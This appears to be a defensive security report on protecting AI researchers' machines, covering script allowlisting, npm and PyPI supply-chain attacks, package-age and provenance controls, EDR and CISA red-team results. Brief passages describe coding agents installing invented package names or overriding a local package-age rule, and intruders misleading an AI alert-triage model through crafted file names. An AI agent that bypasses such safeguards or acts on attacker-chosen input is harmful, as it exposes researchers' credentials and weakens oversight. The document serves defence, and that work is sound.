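Windows relies on the interpreter to enforce the allowlist on scripts. PowerShell, Microsoft's own scripting tool, checks with App Control before it runs a script, and it runs unapproved scripts with many features disabled. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* warns that many Python engines don't make this check. An organisation that approves one of these engines implicitly approves every script the engine runs. Script enforcement is on by default, but it doesn't restrict scripts run by these engines, so it won't interrupt research or protect it.

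Checking compiled libraries has more effect. Many Python packages contain libraries without a publisher's signature, so a policy that covered libraries would block their import until someone approved the files. A researcher who tries three new packages in an afternoon might need dozens of approvals.

Some commercial security products can control Python scripts themselves, but buyers should check which Python versions each product supports. Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* lists Python 2.7 and 3.0 to 3.8. Version 3.8 came out in 2019, and much current research code needs a newer version.

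#### fapolicyd's stricter policy

On Linux, fapolicyd checks files when a program opens them as well as when a program starts, so it can stop Python from reading an unapproved script even though Python itself is approved. Its default policy requires every library and Python module to be trusted. The developers say one purpose is to deal with users who install Python packages in their home folders, as researchers often do.

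A new script in the researcher's home folder wouldn't run under this policy. An administrator could add it to the trusted list, but Red Hat says that changing a trusted file removes its trust until someone updates the list, and the researcher might edit the script fifty times a day. The policy makes more sense on a server that runs the same reviewed code for months.

Administrators can relax the policy for Python and may still pass a security inspection. STIG Viewer's *The RHEL 8 fapolicy module must be configured to employ a deny-all* (2026) reproduces a US defence department requirement to block anything unapproved. Its example configuration includes a line that appears to let Python 3.7 open any Python source file. An inspector could therefore find the required "deny-all" rule at the end of the list while unapproved Python scripts still ran.

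#### The Linux kernel's check for scripts

Linux has a newer option that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a file would be allowed to run as a program. Two switches control how the interpreter should use the result. When the first is on, the interpreter should refuse any file that fails the check. When the second is on, it should refuse typed commands and snippets, and accept piped text only if it comes from a file that passes.

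Both switches are off by default. The kernel's documentation suggests using only the first for ordinary user sessions, where it can protect a trusted user who runs a bad script by mistake. Notebooks would keep working with that setting. On a simple setup, though, the researcher can mark her own scripts as executable, and so can malware running under her account.

A stricter policy can require a trusted signature or a protected source. Huang (2025), in *ipe*, proposed using the new check to extend IPE to scripts. Phoronix's *Linux 6.19 will allow enforcing IPE security checks on indirectly executed scripts* reported that the change was coming in that kernel version. Such a policy would close much of the gap for script files, but the researcher couldn't run a script she had just written unless someone signed it. Turning on the second switch would also stop her from using Python's prompt and,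 if the notebook software followed it, her notebooks.

The kernel's check has no effect on scripts unless the interpreter uses it. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference still listed changes to Python and other interpreters as a next step, along with changes to the system library that loads compiled code. A workstation with a new enough kernel may therefore have the check but no programs that use it.

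An attacker may also be able to change a script after the kernel's check approves it and before the interpreter finishes reading it. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting interpreters lock the file during that time. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, rejected the idea because he thought applications should solve the problem themselves and that the lock would break other software. The risk is lower on systems where nobody can modify approved scripts, but users of research machines usually can.

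#### Python's audit hooks

Python can expose what it is doing through two hooks, which are points where an organisation can attach its own code. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) is the design document for these hooks, and Python has included both since version 3.8.

One hook runs whenever Python opens a file to execute it. The organisation's code can check the file against an approved list and refuse it if it is not listed. This covers scripts and imported Python modules, but not pickle files or text that a running program passes to Python as code.

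The other, called the audit hook, runs when Python takes certain actions, such as compiling code, importing a module, loading a compiled library or connecting to the internet. It can receive the text of the code being compiled, so it can cover typed commands and notebook cells as well as scripts. It also runs when a pickle file looks up a function, which could reveal a malicious model file. The organisation's code can record the action, block it or shut Python down. However, once a compiled library has loaded, it can call the operating system directly without triggering the hook again.

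The hooks do nothing until an organisation attaches code to them, and it usually has to supply its own build of Python to make sure they are always on. A researcher who installs another Python through conda gets a copy without those hooks. The security team would have to block that copy or add hooks to it, and conda makes it easy to create a new copy for every project.

Dower reports no significant slowdown when nobody has attached a hook. Most benchmarks ran between 5% faster and 5% slower than before. Those tests don't show how much an active hook slows Python, which depends on what the organisation's code does, so a research group should measure that on its own jobs. The records also need protection, because researchers sometimes paste keys into notebook cells.

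Dower argues that detection matters much more than early prevention during an intrusion, since blocking one method generally drives attackers to another that is harder to detect. He doesn't present the hooks as a sandbox, a confined space where untrusted code can run safely. He writes that past attempts to build one inside Python all failed because ordinary features need the same abilities an attacker would use.

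That argument is stronger for a research machine than for a server with a fixed set of scripts, where blocking everything else disrupts little. Recording what Python does can allow notebooks, new scripts and freshly compiled code to keep working. But as with EDR, the records are useful only if they are sent off the machine quickly and someone acts on them.

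## What stops a malicious package that a researcher installs?

An allowlist that approves Python does little to control the packages Python loads. Other defences have to keep a malicious package off the laptop or limit what its code can read once it runs. OpenAI was introducing such defences in May 2026 when an attack reached two machines that didn't have them yet.

### Axios, TanStack and OpenAI

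OpenAI's trouble began six weeks earlier with Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two poisoned versions on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Google's analysis, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), attributes the attack to a North Korea-linked group that is usually motivated by money. The poisoned versions pulled in another package with an install script, a program that npm runs automatically during installation. The script put a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux machines.

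At OpenAI, the poisoned version ran in an automated job that signs the company's Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in the job, which identified a component by a label that can be reassigned to new code instead of by a fixed version, and set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably hadn't obtained the signing certificate, but the company replaced it anyway.

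On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages belonged to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malware ran during installation and collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for building software securely, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

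OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware affected two employee devices, but not what work the employees did. The attackers got into some of the code repositories those employees could open and took "limited credential material". The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company isolated the machines, ended login sessions and replaced all the credentials in those repositories. It also asked Mac users to update their apps, for the second time in five weeks, so that it could retire a certificate.

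OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Misuse could have harmed other organisations too, because an allowlist rule that approves everything OpenAI signs could also approve a program that a thief signed with those certificates.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had sped up work on a minimum age for new packages and on software to check where packages come from. It was introducing these controls in phases, and the two devices didn't yet have the settings that OpenAI says would have prevented the download. A phased rollout is reasonable, since a bad package setting can stop everyone's work at once. But people with access to repositories containing signing certificates should be in the first phase. Keeping those certificates out of ordinary repositories would also have limited the damage.

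### Poisoned Python packages

AI researchers get most of their Python packages from PyPI, the public Python registry, or through conda. In March 2026 attackers uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its automated checks.

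One of the poisoned LiteLLM versions added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts in the environment where that version is installed. The malware could therefore steal a researcher's keys even if she never imported LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the package, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and a separate analysis of PyPI's public data found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best because it runs the registry, but nobody has explained the difference. Downloads may also outnumber infected machines, since automated systems can download a package many times.

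Many victims may have installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. In *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”*, a collection from his programming blog, Willison relays a count of 2,337 such packages, about 88% of which would have accepted a poisoned version.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious releases. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that this malware also ran when Python started. It could also download and run more code, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026).

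In November, attackers released two poisoned versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that both came from the genuine publisher's account. A researcher who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong.

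### A minimum age for new releases

A minimum release age, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version published within the last few days and choose an older one. The delay gives other people time to find the malware. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in under three hours in March and took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, another package poisoned around the same time. The malicious Axios versions were available for about three hours.

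Researchers outside TanStack noticed its malicious packages in about 20 minutes, but removing them took longer. Under npm's rules, a maintainer can withdraw a version only if no one else's package depends on it, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove the versions that other packages depended on. Someone who installed one of these packages with a minimum release age of three days would in most cases have received the version from 15 March.

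Suppose a research group sets a three-day minimum, and an attacker poisons version 2.1 of a data-loading library. The table compares malware that acts immediately with malware that waits a month, assuming that PyPI removes the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the malware first acts.

| | Acts immediately | Waits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker publishes version 2.1 | 1 June, 9:00 | 1 June, 9:00 |
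| Malware first acts | 1 June, 9:00 | 1 July, 9:00 |
| PyPI removes version 2.1 | 1 June, 11:32 | 1 July, 11:32 |
| Three-day minimum would allow version 2.1 | 4 June, 9:00 | 4 June, 9:00 |
| A researcher installing at 10:00 on 1 June gets | Clean version 2.0 | Clean version 2.0 |
| A researcher installing on 10 June gets | Clean version 2.0 | Poisoned version 2.1 |

The researcher who installed at 10:00 on 1 June would have received the malware in both cases without the minimum. The minimum protects her from the fast attack, because version 2.1 disappears almost three days before her installer would accept it. In the slow attack, it only delays the arrival of the malicious version.

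A 31-day minimum package age would stop this attack, but the attacker could wait 60 days instead, and the group would always be using software at least a month old. A longer wait is riskier for the attacker, because someone may read the code or the maintainers may replace it with a clean version 2.2.

Automated scanners can sometimes find malware before it runs, but attackers are trying to make this harder. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes packages whose hidden malware needs other Python packages to unlock it. A scanner that examines each package separately might miss the malware.

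A few thousand AI researchers waiting three days to install new releases probably wouldn't slow the discovery of malicious ones much. Security companies scan new releases whether or not their customers install them, and outside researchers found the TanStack attack. But concerned users also sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and some of them had presumably just installed it, so some warnings would probably come later if everyone waited.

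Most of the main package tools now support a minimum age. Willison lists npm, pnpm and Yarn for JavaScript, and pip and uv for Python. Since April 2026, pip has accepted a setting such as "three days". According to the blog Crawley Systems, pnpm 11 turned on a minimum age by default two weeks before the TanStack attack, while npm and Yarn users still had to turn it on themselves. Each tool has its own setting, so a rule for pip doesn't cover npm or conda. An organisation can send all these settings to its machines from its management server.

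#### Urgent security fixes

A minimum age also delays fixes for security flaws. If a library's maintainers fix a serious flaw on Monday morning, a group with a three-day minimum gets the fix on Thursday. That misses RAND's two-day deadline for critical updates at SL3.

PyPI therefore recommends pairing the minimum release age with a tool that checks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update services, skip the delay for security updates by default. A researcher can also have pip or uv install the newest version of a package immediately.

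These exceptions should depend on a published security advisory, not on release notes, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Exempting trusted publishers is also risky. Most organisations would trust Microsoft, and exempting its packages would have let the poisoned agent-framework through.

On a laptop, waiting three days before installing new package releases is usually worthwhile, even though it also delays security fixes. Many library flaws matter mainly on servers that accept requests from strangers, whereas a poisoned package can steal keys from any machine that installs it. Flaws in software that opens downloaded datasets or models matter on laptops too, so the group should install those fixes without waiting.

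### Lock files and internal mirrors

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, so the installer fetches the same files each time, even if someone has published a newer version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the March attack had no fixed version and took the latest. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was not affected. But in October the attackers also served malicious LiteLLM packages through Docker, the container service.

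Lock files don't help when a researcher adds a package or updates the locked versions, and they keep installing whatever versions she chose, including the dormant version 2.1. A list of version numbers without hashes is weaker, because the file installed for a given version might change. In July 2026, PyPI blocked one way this could happen by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old.

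An internal mirror is a company server that supplies researchers' machines with copies of public packages, so they don't download from PyPI or npm directly. The mirror can apply the same minimum package age to every laptop, workstation and container, and can block a version as soon as someone reports it. Its records also show which machines downloaded that version. A mirror with a minimum package age might have protected OpenAI's two devices even before the new settings reached them, if all package downloads had gone through it.

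A package mirror can keep serving a malicious package after the public registry has removed it, so Larsen and colleagues advise clearing shared and local copies after an attack. The mirror is also a tempting target, since whoever controls it can send malware to every researcher who uses it.

Researchers can bypass a mirror without meaning to. The code for a new paper is often available only on GitHub, and pip can install it directly from there. If the organisation blocks installs from GitHub, someone has to copy new projects to the mirror quickly. If it allows them, the mirror's minimum package age won't apply to the newest and least-tested code.

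### Turning off install scripts

Both the Axios and TanStack malware ran during installation, so turning off npm's install scripts would have stopped it from starting that way. The TanStack advisory suggests doing this as a temporary defence. Some packages need their scripts to compile a component or download a missing file, so an organisation that makes the change permanent will need a list of exceptions.

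Python packages can run code during installation too, if they come as source code that the laptop has to build. pip has an option to install only ready-built packages, though some research packages have no ready-built version.

Blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped the Python attacks described above, because the LiteLLM and agent-framework malware ran when Python started or when a program imported the package. A researcher normally installs a package to use it, so blocking the install script often delays the malware by only a minute or two. It helps more when the malicious code is in a dependency that the researcher's program never loads.

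### Why valid provenance did not expose the TanStack packages

Provenance is a signed record of the source code and automated build job that produced a package. An installer can reject a package if the record is missing or lists the wrong repository. This check works well against an impostor package with a similar name. It can also catch an attacker who steals a publishing password and uploads a package from their own computer, provided the real project normally supplies provenance.

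The March attack on LiteLLM shows why that condition matters. The attackers apparently skipped the project's release process and uploaded the packages directly. A missing record would not have looked unusual, because LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the system that supplies these records, only after the attack.

The TanStack packages did have valid records, because the attackers took over the project's real release job. SLSA describes how this happened:

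1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any member of the public can. An automated job ran the proposed code with more access than a stranger's code should have.
2. That code altered a store of saved files that several of TanStack's jobs shared.
3. A genuine release job later loaded the altered files. The attackers' code took the job's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish and sign the poisoned packages.

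The records accurately listed the repository, build service and release job, so a check against the expected values would have passed. They didn't show that the attackers' code was also running inside the job.

npm's provenance meets level 2 of SLSA's build levels, which makes the record authentic. Level 3 also requires the build service to isolate jobs, so that one job can't alter another's saved files and no job can reach the signing secrets. Some reports said the TanStack packages had met level 3, but SLSA disagrees because the build service didn't isolate its jobs. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on the shared store and the exposed token. Even level 3 wouldn't protect users if a maintainer approved malicious source code.

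The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release jobs failed, yet new packages still appeared. This clue was outside the records, and standard provenance tools don't check for it. TanStack admitted that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests had passed, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

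As another safeguard, an independent group can rebuild the package from its public source code. Its build wouldn't use TanStack's altered files, so it should produce a clean package that differs from the poisoned one. Google runs such a service, OSS Rebuild. Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in it in July 2025, but many of the smaller packages researchers use were not among them.

OpenAI was introducing a minimum package age and provenance checks when the attack happened. The provenance checks would probably have accepted the TanStack packages, so the minimum age was the more useful control against this attack.

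### Rules on who may read credential files

Santa, the Mac allowlisting tool, can control which programs start and which programs can read particular files. A security team could allow only the SSH program and a few others to read a researcher's SSH keys. If a malicious package tried to open the key file from within Python, Santa would block it. The rule works as well against a package that has been dormant for a month as against a new one.

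North Pole Security now supplies ready-made rules of this kind to customers of its Workshop server. *Announcing Santa and Workshop 2026.7* (White and Hancox, 2026) describes sets for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and the password manager 1Password. These rules limit which programs can reach each app's cookies, login sessions and stored credentials. Linux can impose similar limits through systems such as AppArmor, but someone has to write and maintain the rules.

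These rules are harder to apply to Python, which often needs to read credentials for legitimate work. When a researcher's script connects to cloud storage, the cloud company's library may read her key file in the same Python process as every other package the script imports. A rule based on the program has to let all of those packages read the file, or none.

Larsen and colleagues recommend moving keys from plain files into the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys. A small approved program can then fetch a key and give the script a temporary token. A malicious package in that script may still read the token. The agent-framework malware searched credential files and the settings that programs keep in memory, and it requested new tokens from cloud services. OpenSourceMalware points out that even a short-lived token is useful if the malware sends it to the thief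 immediately. But a token that expires in an hour and gives access to one storage folder is much less useful to a thief than a permanent key to the whole account.

The organisation still has to find affected machines after an attack. Santa can now list the packages installed on each Mac, including those from PyPI and npm, so the security team can search for a compromised version by number. Any key the package could have read needs replacing, even if the researcher has since updated or removed the package.

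### Coding agents as installers

A coding agent trying to fix a failed script may install several packages within minutes. It normally runs under the researcher's account, so a malicious package gets the same access to her files as if she had installed it herself. If the agent asks permission for each install, she may start approving requests without reading them.

The language model behind an agent sometimes invents a plausible package name, and an attacker can register that name and wait for an agent to install it. This is called "slopsquatting", a term noted on Willison's blog. Requiring packages to reach a minimum age before installation gives little protection if the attacker registered the name months ago. A mirror that supplies only reviewed packages would block the attack, but the agent would have to wait whenever it needed a package that hadn't been reviewed.

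A minimum age set on the laptop is also easy to override, because a single command can tell pip to ignore it. An agent that can't find the version it needs may well run that command. The organisation should enforce the rule on the mirror and block direct access to the public registries, so that changing a local setting doesn't bypass it.

Agents have their own add-ons, including MCP servers, which connect them to other services, and skills, which give them instructions for particular tasks. White and Hancox note that both typically run with the user's full privileges and that company security tools have mostly overlooked them.

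The same speed can help defenders. Callum McMahon, who reported the March LiteLLM attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to decide what to do. Claude examined a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container.

A sandbox can confine an agent or interpreter to certain files and network connections during everyday work. Santa gained a test version of this feature for Workshop customers in June 2026. *Announcing Santa 2026.5* (White, 2026) gives the example of a tool that can read the user's home folder but can't use the network. A coding agent usually needs the network to reach its model and download packages, so its sandbox has to be looser. The most useful restriction is to limit the agent to one project folder that doesn't contain the researcher's SSH keys or browser sessions.

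## How does endpoint detection work, and how has it done in tests?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) can record what an approved program does after it starts, which most allowlisting tools don't monitor. If a poisoned package makes Python open a file of cloud keys and contact an unfamiliar server, an EDR product may record both actions. A rule or a person then has to identify them as theft, even though Python routinely does both for legitimate reasons on a research machine.

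### One event, from sensor to isolation

Suppose the fake profiling tool from the earlier example opens the researcher's cloud key file at 18:40 on a Friday. The operating system notifies the EDR sensor, the part of the product that receives events. So far the event contains a process number, a file path, a user account and a time.

The EDR software adds context to each event it records. It looks up the tool's hash and code signature, notes which program launched it, and links the event to others from the same process, such as the startup entry the tool created a minute earlier. It also discards many events, because compiling one large project can open hundreds of thousands of files. Nobody can search for a discarded event later, even if it turns out to matter. The remaining records usually reach the vendor's server within seconds, or when the laptop next goes online.

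Rules on the laptop and the server then check the record. A rule for a known bad item, such as the hash of a catalogued implant, rarely raises a false alarm but misses anything new. A behaviour rule might flag any unsigned program that opens a key file within a day of arriving on the machine. It could catch a new tool, but it would also flag many harmless programs. Other rules compare activity with a baseline, a profile of what is normal for that machine or its user.

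Here the behaviour rule matches at 18:41, and the product raises a medium-severity alert. It groups this alert with the new startup entry, so the security operations centre (SOC) gets one case instead of two. Some rules can also stop the program automatically, but organisations tend to reserve that for rules that are almost never wrong.

An analyst opens the case at 18:55, checks where the tool came from and finds that nobody else in the company runs it. The obvious next step is to phone the researcher. Asking her who recommended the tool is better than asking only whether she ran it, because she will truthfully answer yes to that and the analyst may close the case.

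At 19:05 the analyst isolates the laptop. The EDR software blocks every network connection except its own, so the intruder loses contact with the tool, but the analyst can still collect files from the machine. The tool had already sent out the cloud key at 18:40, so someone also has to cancel the key and end the researcher's login sessions, or the intruder can carry on from another computer. Isolation works much better against an implant that needs weeks of contact than against a program that copies everything at once.

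### What sensors record on macOS, Windows and Linux

| System | Main sources of events | Usually recorded | Common gaps on a research machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Apple's EndpointSecurity interface, which Santa also uses | Program launches, file access, new startup items, attempts to control other programs | Network traffic, unless the product also uses a separate Apple interface; activity inside Linux containers |
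| Windows | Notifications to a driver in the kernel, event tracing, and an interface for scanning scripts | Much the same, plus changes to the registry (the Windows settings database) and the text of PowerShell scripts | The text of Python code; activity inside Linux containers |
| Linux | eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, or the older audit system | Program launches, file access and network connections, including those of containers | Kernels the product doesn't support; users with full administrator rights |

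On a Mac, the sensor runs outside the kernel, which limits the harm a faulty sensor can do, but it depends on what Apple chooses to report. If the sensor falls behind, macOS may drop some notifications. A large compilation is a likely time for this. macOS numbers the notifications so that the sensor can count how many it missed.

Windows sensors traditionally include a kernel driver, which gives them a detailed record of activity but means a bad update can crash the machine. Windows also lets a scripting tool submit text to security products before running it. PowerShell uses this interface, but standard Python does not.

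Detection coverage is most uneven on Linux. Containers on a Linux workstation share its kernel, so an eBPF sensor can record the programs running in them. On a laptop, containers usually run in a virtual machine that the sensor can't monitor. But researchers install new kernels to support new GPUs, and a sensor may record little or nothing until its vendor supports the new version. Someone with full administrator rights can also usually stop a Linux sensor. The SOC could treat a machine that stops reporting as suspicious, but laptops also stop reporting whenever their owners close the lid.

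The standard sensors don't show which package inside a Python process opened a file, or which notebook cell triggered it. They record only that Python, started by the notebook software, opened the file. An organisation could get the missing detail by attaching its own code to Python's audit hooks. EDR products also generally don't record what runs on the GPU.

### Why research looks like an attack

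Many ordinary research tasks produce the same records as the five stages of an intrusion.

| Research task | What EDR records | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package from source | Python downloads files and starts a compiler | Malware arriving and running |
| Testing a freshly compiled program | An unsigned file starts seconds after its creation | An implant unpacking itself |
| Attaching a debugger to a frozen training job | One program reads another's memory | Password theft |
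| Using a notebook on a remote workstation | An encrypted tunnel stays open for hours | An intruder's control channel |
| Restarting a job automatically after a crash | A new scheduled task | Persistence |
| Starting an experiment on 64 machines | One key logs in to 64 machines within a minute | Onward movement |
| Sharing a dataset with a collaborator | Hundreds of gigabytes leave the machine | Data theft |

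CISA's red team attacks organisations, with their permission, to test their defences. In a test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the team kept access through scheduled tasks, moved between Linux servers with stolen SSH keys, and ran Python scripts from memory to avoid leaving files on disk. All three activities would look normal on a GPU workstation.

Defenders did catch the team's use of one powerful SSH key, because the team logged in to several machines with it at unusual times and for unusual durations. These signs would be weaker evidence at an AI developer, where experiments run all night and a deadline can double working hours. Coding agents make unusual activity even harder to spot, because they run commands under the researcher's account at any hour and much faster than a person could.

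Context helps detection more than a longer list of suspicious actions does. A debugger attached to a researcher's own training job is routine, but one attached to her password manager is suspicious. A login to 64 cluster machines is less suspicious if the job scheduler has just assigned her those machines. To use this context, the SOC needs records from the scheduler and the code repository as well as from EDR.

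### Ten real alerts among 120,000

An organisation with 2,000 machines, each producing five false alerts a month, would get 120,000 false alerts a year, or about 330 a day. If one real intrusion added ten alerts, an analyst who picked one of the year's alerts at random would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of picking a real one.

Reading all the false alerts at ten minutes each would take 20,000 hours a year, the work of about 12 full-time analysts. Suppose the organisation can read only 12,000 alerts a year, and that an analyst who reads a real alert recognises it half the time. The chance of catching the intrusion then depends heavily on how the SOC chooses which alerts to read.

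| How the SOC chooses | Alerts read in a year | Chance of recognising at least one real alert |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all alerts | About 12,000 | 40% |
| The tenth with the highest severity, when the real alerts rate only medium | About 12,000 | 0% |
| All alerts, after changing the rules to remove 90% of false ones and, by accident, half of the real ones | About 12,000 | 97% |

The last row has the best result even though the new rules lose five of the ten real alerts. The calculation assumes that the analysts judge each alert independently, but if one analyst decides that the profiling tool is harmless, the SOC will probably close the next four alerts about it too. The true figure would therefore be lower than 97%, but the order of the three rows should stay the same unless the real alerts rate highest.

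Grouping alerts by machine and time can also help. If the false alerts arrived independently over 160 working hours a month, three or more would land on the same machine in the same hour only about 19 times a year across the whole organisation. An intrusion that set off ten alerts in an evening would stand out. But false alerts also arrive in bursts, because one new research tool can trigger several detection rules at once.

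Research machines could easily raise the number of false alerts. If 200 of the 2,000 machines belonged to researchers and each produced 30 false alerts a month, the yearly total would rise to 180,000, and a tenth of the machines would account for 40% of it. Tired SOC analysts might then exempt researchers' project folders from most rules. That would quickly reduce false alerts, but it would also let an intruder put an implant in those folders with little risk of detection.

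A decoy key avoids much of this problem. The security team puts a cloud key that no real job uses on each laptop and raises an alert if anyone tries to log in with it. A backup program may copy the file, but nothing legitimate should use the key. The alert also works when the thief tries the key from another computer. An intruder who recognises the decoy can avoid the alert by not using the key.

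Language models can take over much of the first review of alerts. If a model could assess an alert for ten cents, assessing all 120,000 would cost $12,000 a year. The model would still need information about who owns a machine and whether the researcher meant to run the program, and someone would have to decide whether it may isolate a workstation without human approval. An intruder could also try to mislead the model by choosing the file names and commands it reads.

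### CISA's comparison of two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two red-team exercises it ran at the same time, using similar methods, on two organisations that had volunteered. Organization A works in government services, and Organization B runs water and wastewater systems. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) quotes CISA's advisory at length.

At Organization A, the testers found a web application with default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, which got them onto four workstations. EDR raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but the testers, who were reading the SOC's email, saw that nobody responded. They also recorded keystrokes and screens on the analysts' workstations, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

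CISA's explanation is close to the invented example above. Thousands of false positives "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity", and because some had higher severity ratings, reading the most severe alerts first would have made the red team's alerts harder to find.

The organisation also had several SOCs, whose endpoint tools gave them no shared view, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Analysts lacked procedures for escalating problems and had little authority to act. They examined a genuine alert about a server that manages Windows machines, could not work out who owned the server, and closed the alert as false. Despite the headline, the software had therefore detected something, and the failure was more in how the staff responded.

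At Organization B, three employees clicked on malicious links. EDR raised a medium-severity alert each time, and the SOC isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the clue as a program that had loaded an unexpected library. This clue is easier to spot on an office computer than on a research machine, where Python routinely loads unfamiliar libraries.

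After the testers lost their access, IT staff who knew about the exercise ran the testers' program on an ordinary internal machine so that the test could continue. From that machine, the testers found a service account's password in a readable configuration file. The account had far more privileges than it needed, and the testers used it to take over the Windows domain, the central system of accounts that controls logins to an organisation's Windows machines. They had already taken over Organization A's domain by a different route.

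At this stage, Organization B's SOC still isolated a machine on the edge of the water control systems when the testers reached it, and Paganini reports that it flagged unusual activity in the cloud after the testers had got in. But the testers reached every employee's email. The SOC responded very quickly to unfamiliar programs on workstations but was much less effective once the testers had valid credentials.

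WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) says the utility did well because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act fast, not because it had a larger budget. This is plausible, but comparing two organisations can't show which difference mattered most. They had different staff and tools, and the phishing emails at Organization A came from inside, which may have made them more convincing. Still, Organization A received alerts and ignored them, so a better sensor alone would probably not have protected it.

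An AI developer could copy Organization B's first response and still lose its research through stolen credentials. Starks reports that neither organisation had a process for cancelling compromised access tokens. If a researcher's laptop is isolated within two minutes on a Friday but her token works until Monday, the intruder can use it all weekend.

### Five months undetected at a federal agency

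CISA ran a longer test at a large US federal agency in 2023 and published the results in July 2024. In the exercise, called SILENTSHIELD, CISA first simulated a nation-state cyber operation without warning the agency's defenders. The whole exercise lasted about eight months, and CISA spent the last three working with the defenders.

The testers entered one part of the network through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw. They also got into the Windows network by phishing an employee who dealt with the public. There they found a password file that a former employee had left on a shared drive, and they eventually took over the domain. After reaching their goals, they tried to attract attention by using a wider range of tools, which were often less sophisticated. Five months after the start, the security operations center (SOC) still didn't appear to be investigating, so the testers told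 it that an intrusion was under way. They didn't reveal which machines or files were involved, because they wanted the defenders to develop their own ways of finding them.

EDR detected and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing program, but CISA found that the defenders did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. EDR kept quarantined files for only 30 days, and the tested agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, so evidence from the start of a five-month intrusion could disappear before anyone looked for it.

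The testers used more than seven kinds of implant, each leaving different traces on disk, in memory and on the network. After finding one, the defenders wrote a rule to detect the way it loaded. The rule detected several similar programs but none of the testers' six other control systems. CISA therefore recommends rules that detect behaviour, such as the creation of any new service, over rules that detect one tool. That advice makes sense, but it is harder to follow on a machine whose owner creates new services herself.

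The agency's monitoring rules were also in a file that every user could read, and some exceptions covered entire folders. The testers read the file and learned where they could place their programs to avoid monitoring. A research group should keep its monitoring rules where ordinary programs can't read them, and exempt specific actions by specific programs rather than whole project folders.

CISA also blamed the lack of allowlisting, which let the testers disguise their tools as legitimate software. The tested agency had no process for tracking what people installed, so analysts had no list to compare with what they found. An allowlisting tool in monitor mode, which blocks nothing, would have produced that list.

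People also made the testers' work easier. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the SOC knowing, while the testers watched them and moved their implants. Staff discussed the investigation through accounts on the compromised network. This is a good reason for an analyst to phone a researcher instead of messaging her on her laptop.

The exercise tested the defenders hard but only partly imitated an attack by a strong state. The testers used known techniques and a publicly known flaw. When one of their implants malfunctioned and sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, the agency's tools did not flag it as anomalous. A real intelligence service with its own zero-days and better discipline could be harder to detect.

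### Too much reliance on EDR

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months at an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. The testers sent phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious programs, and the organisation's defences stopped both. EDR raised an alert at this stage, but defenders neither read nor responded to it, so nobody knew to expect a second attempt from a skilled attacker.

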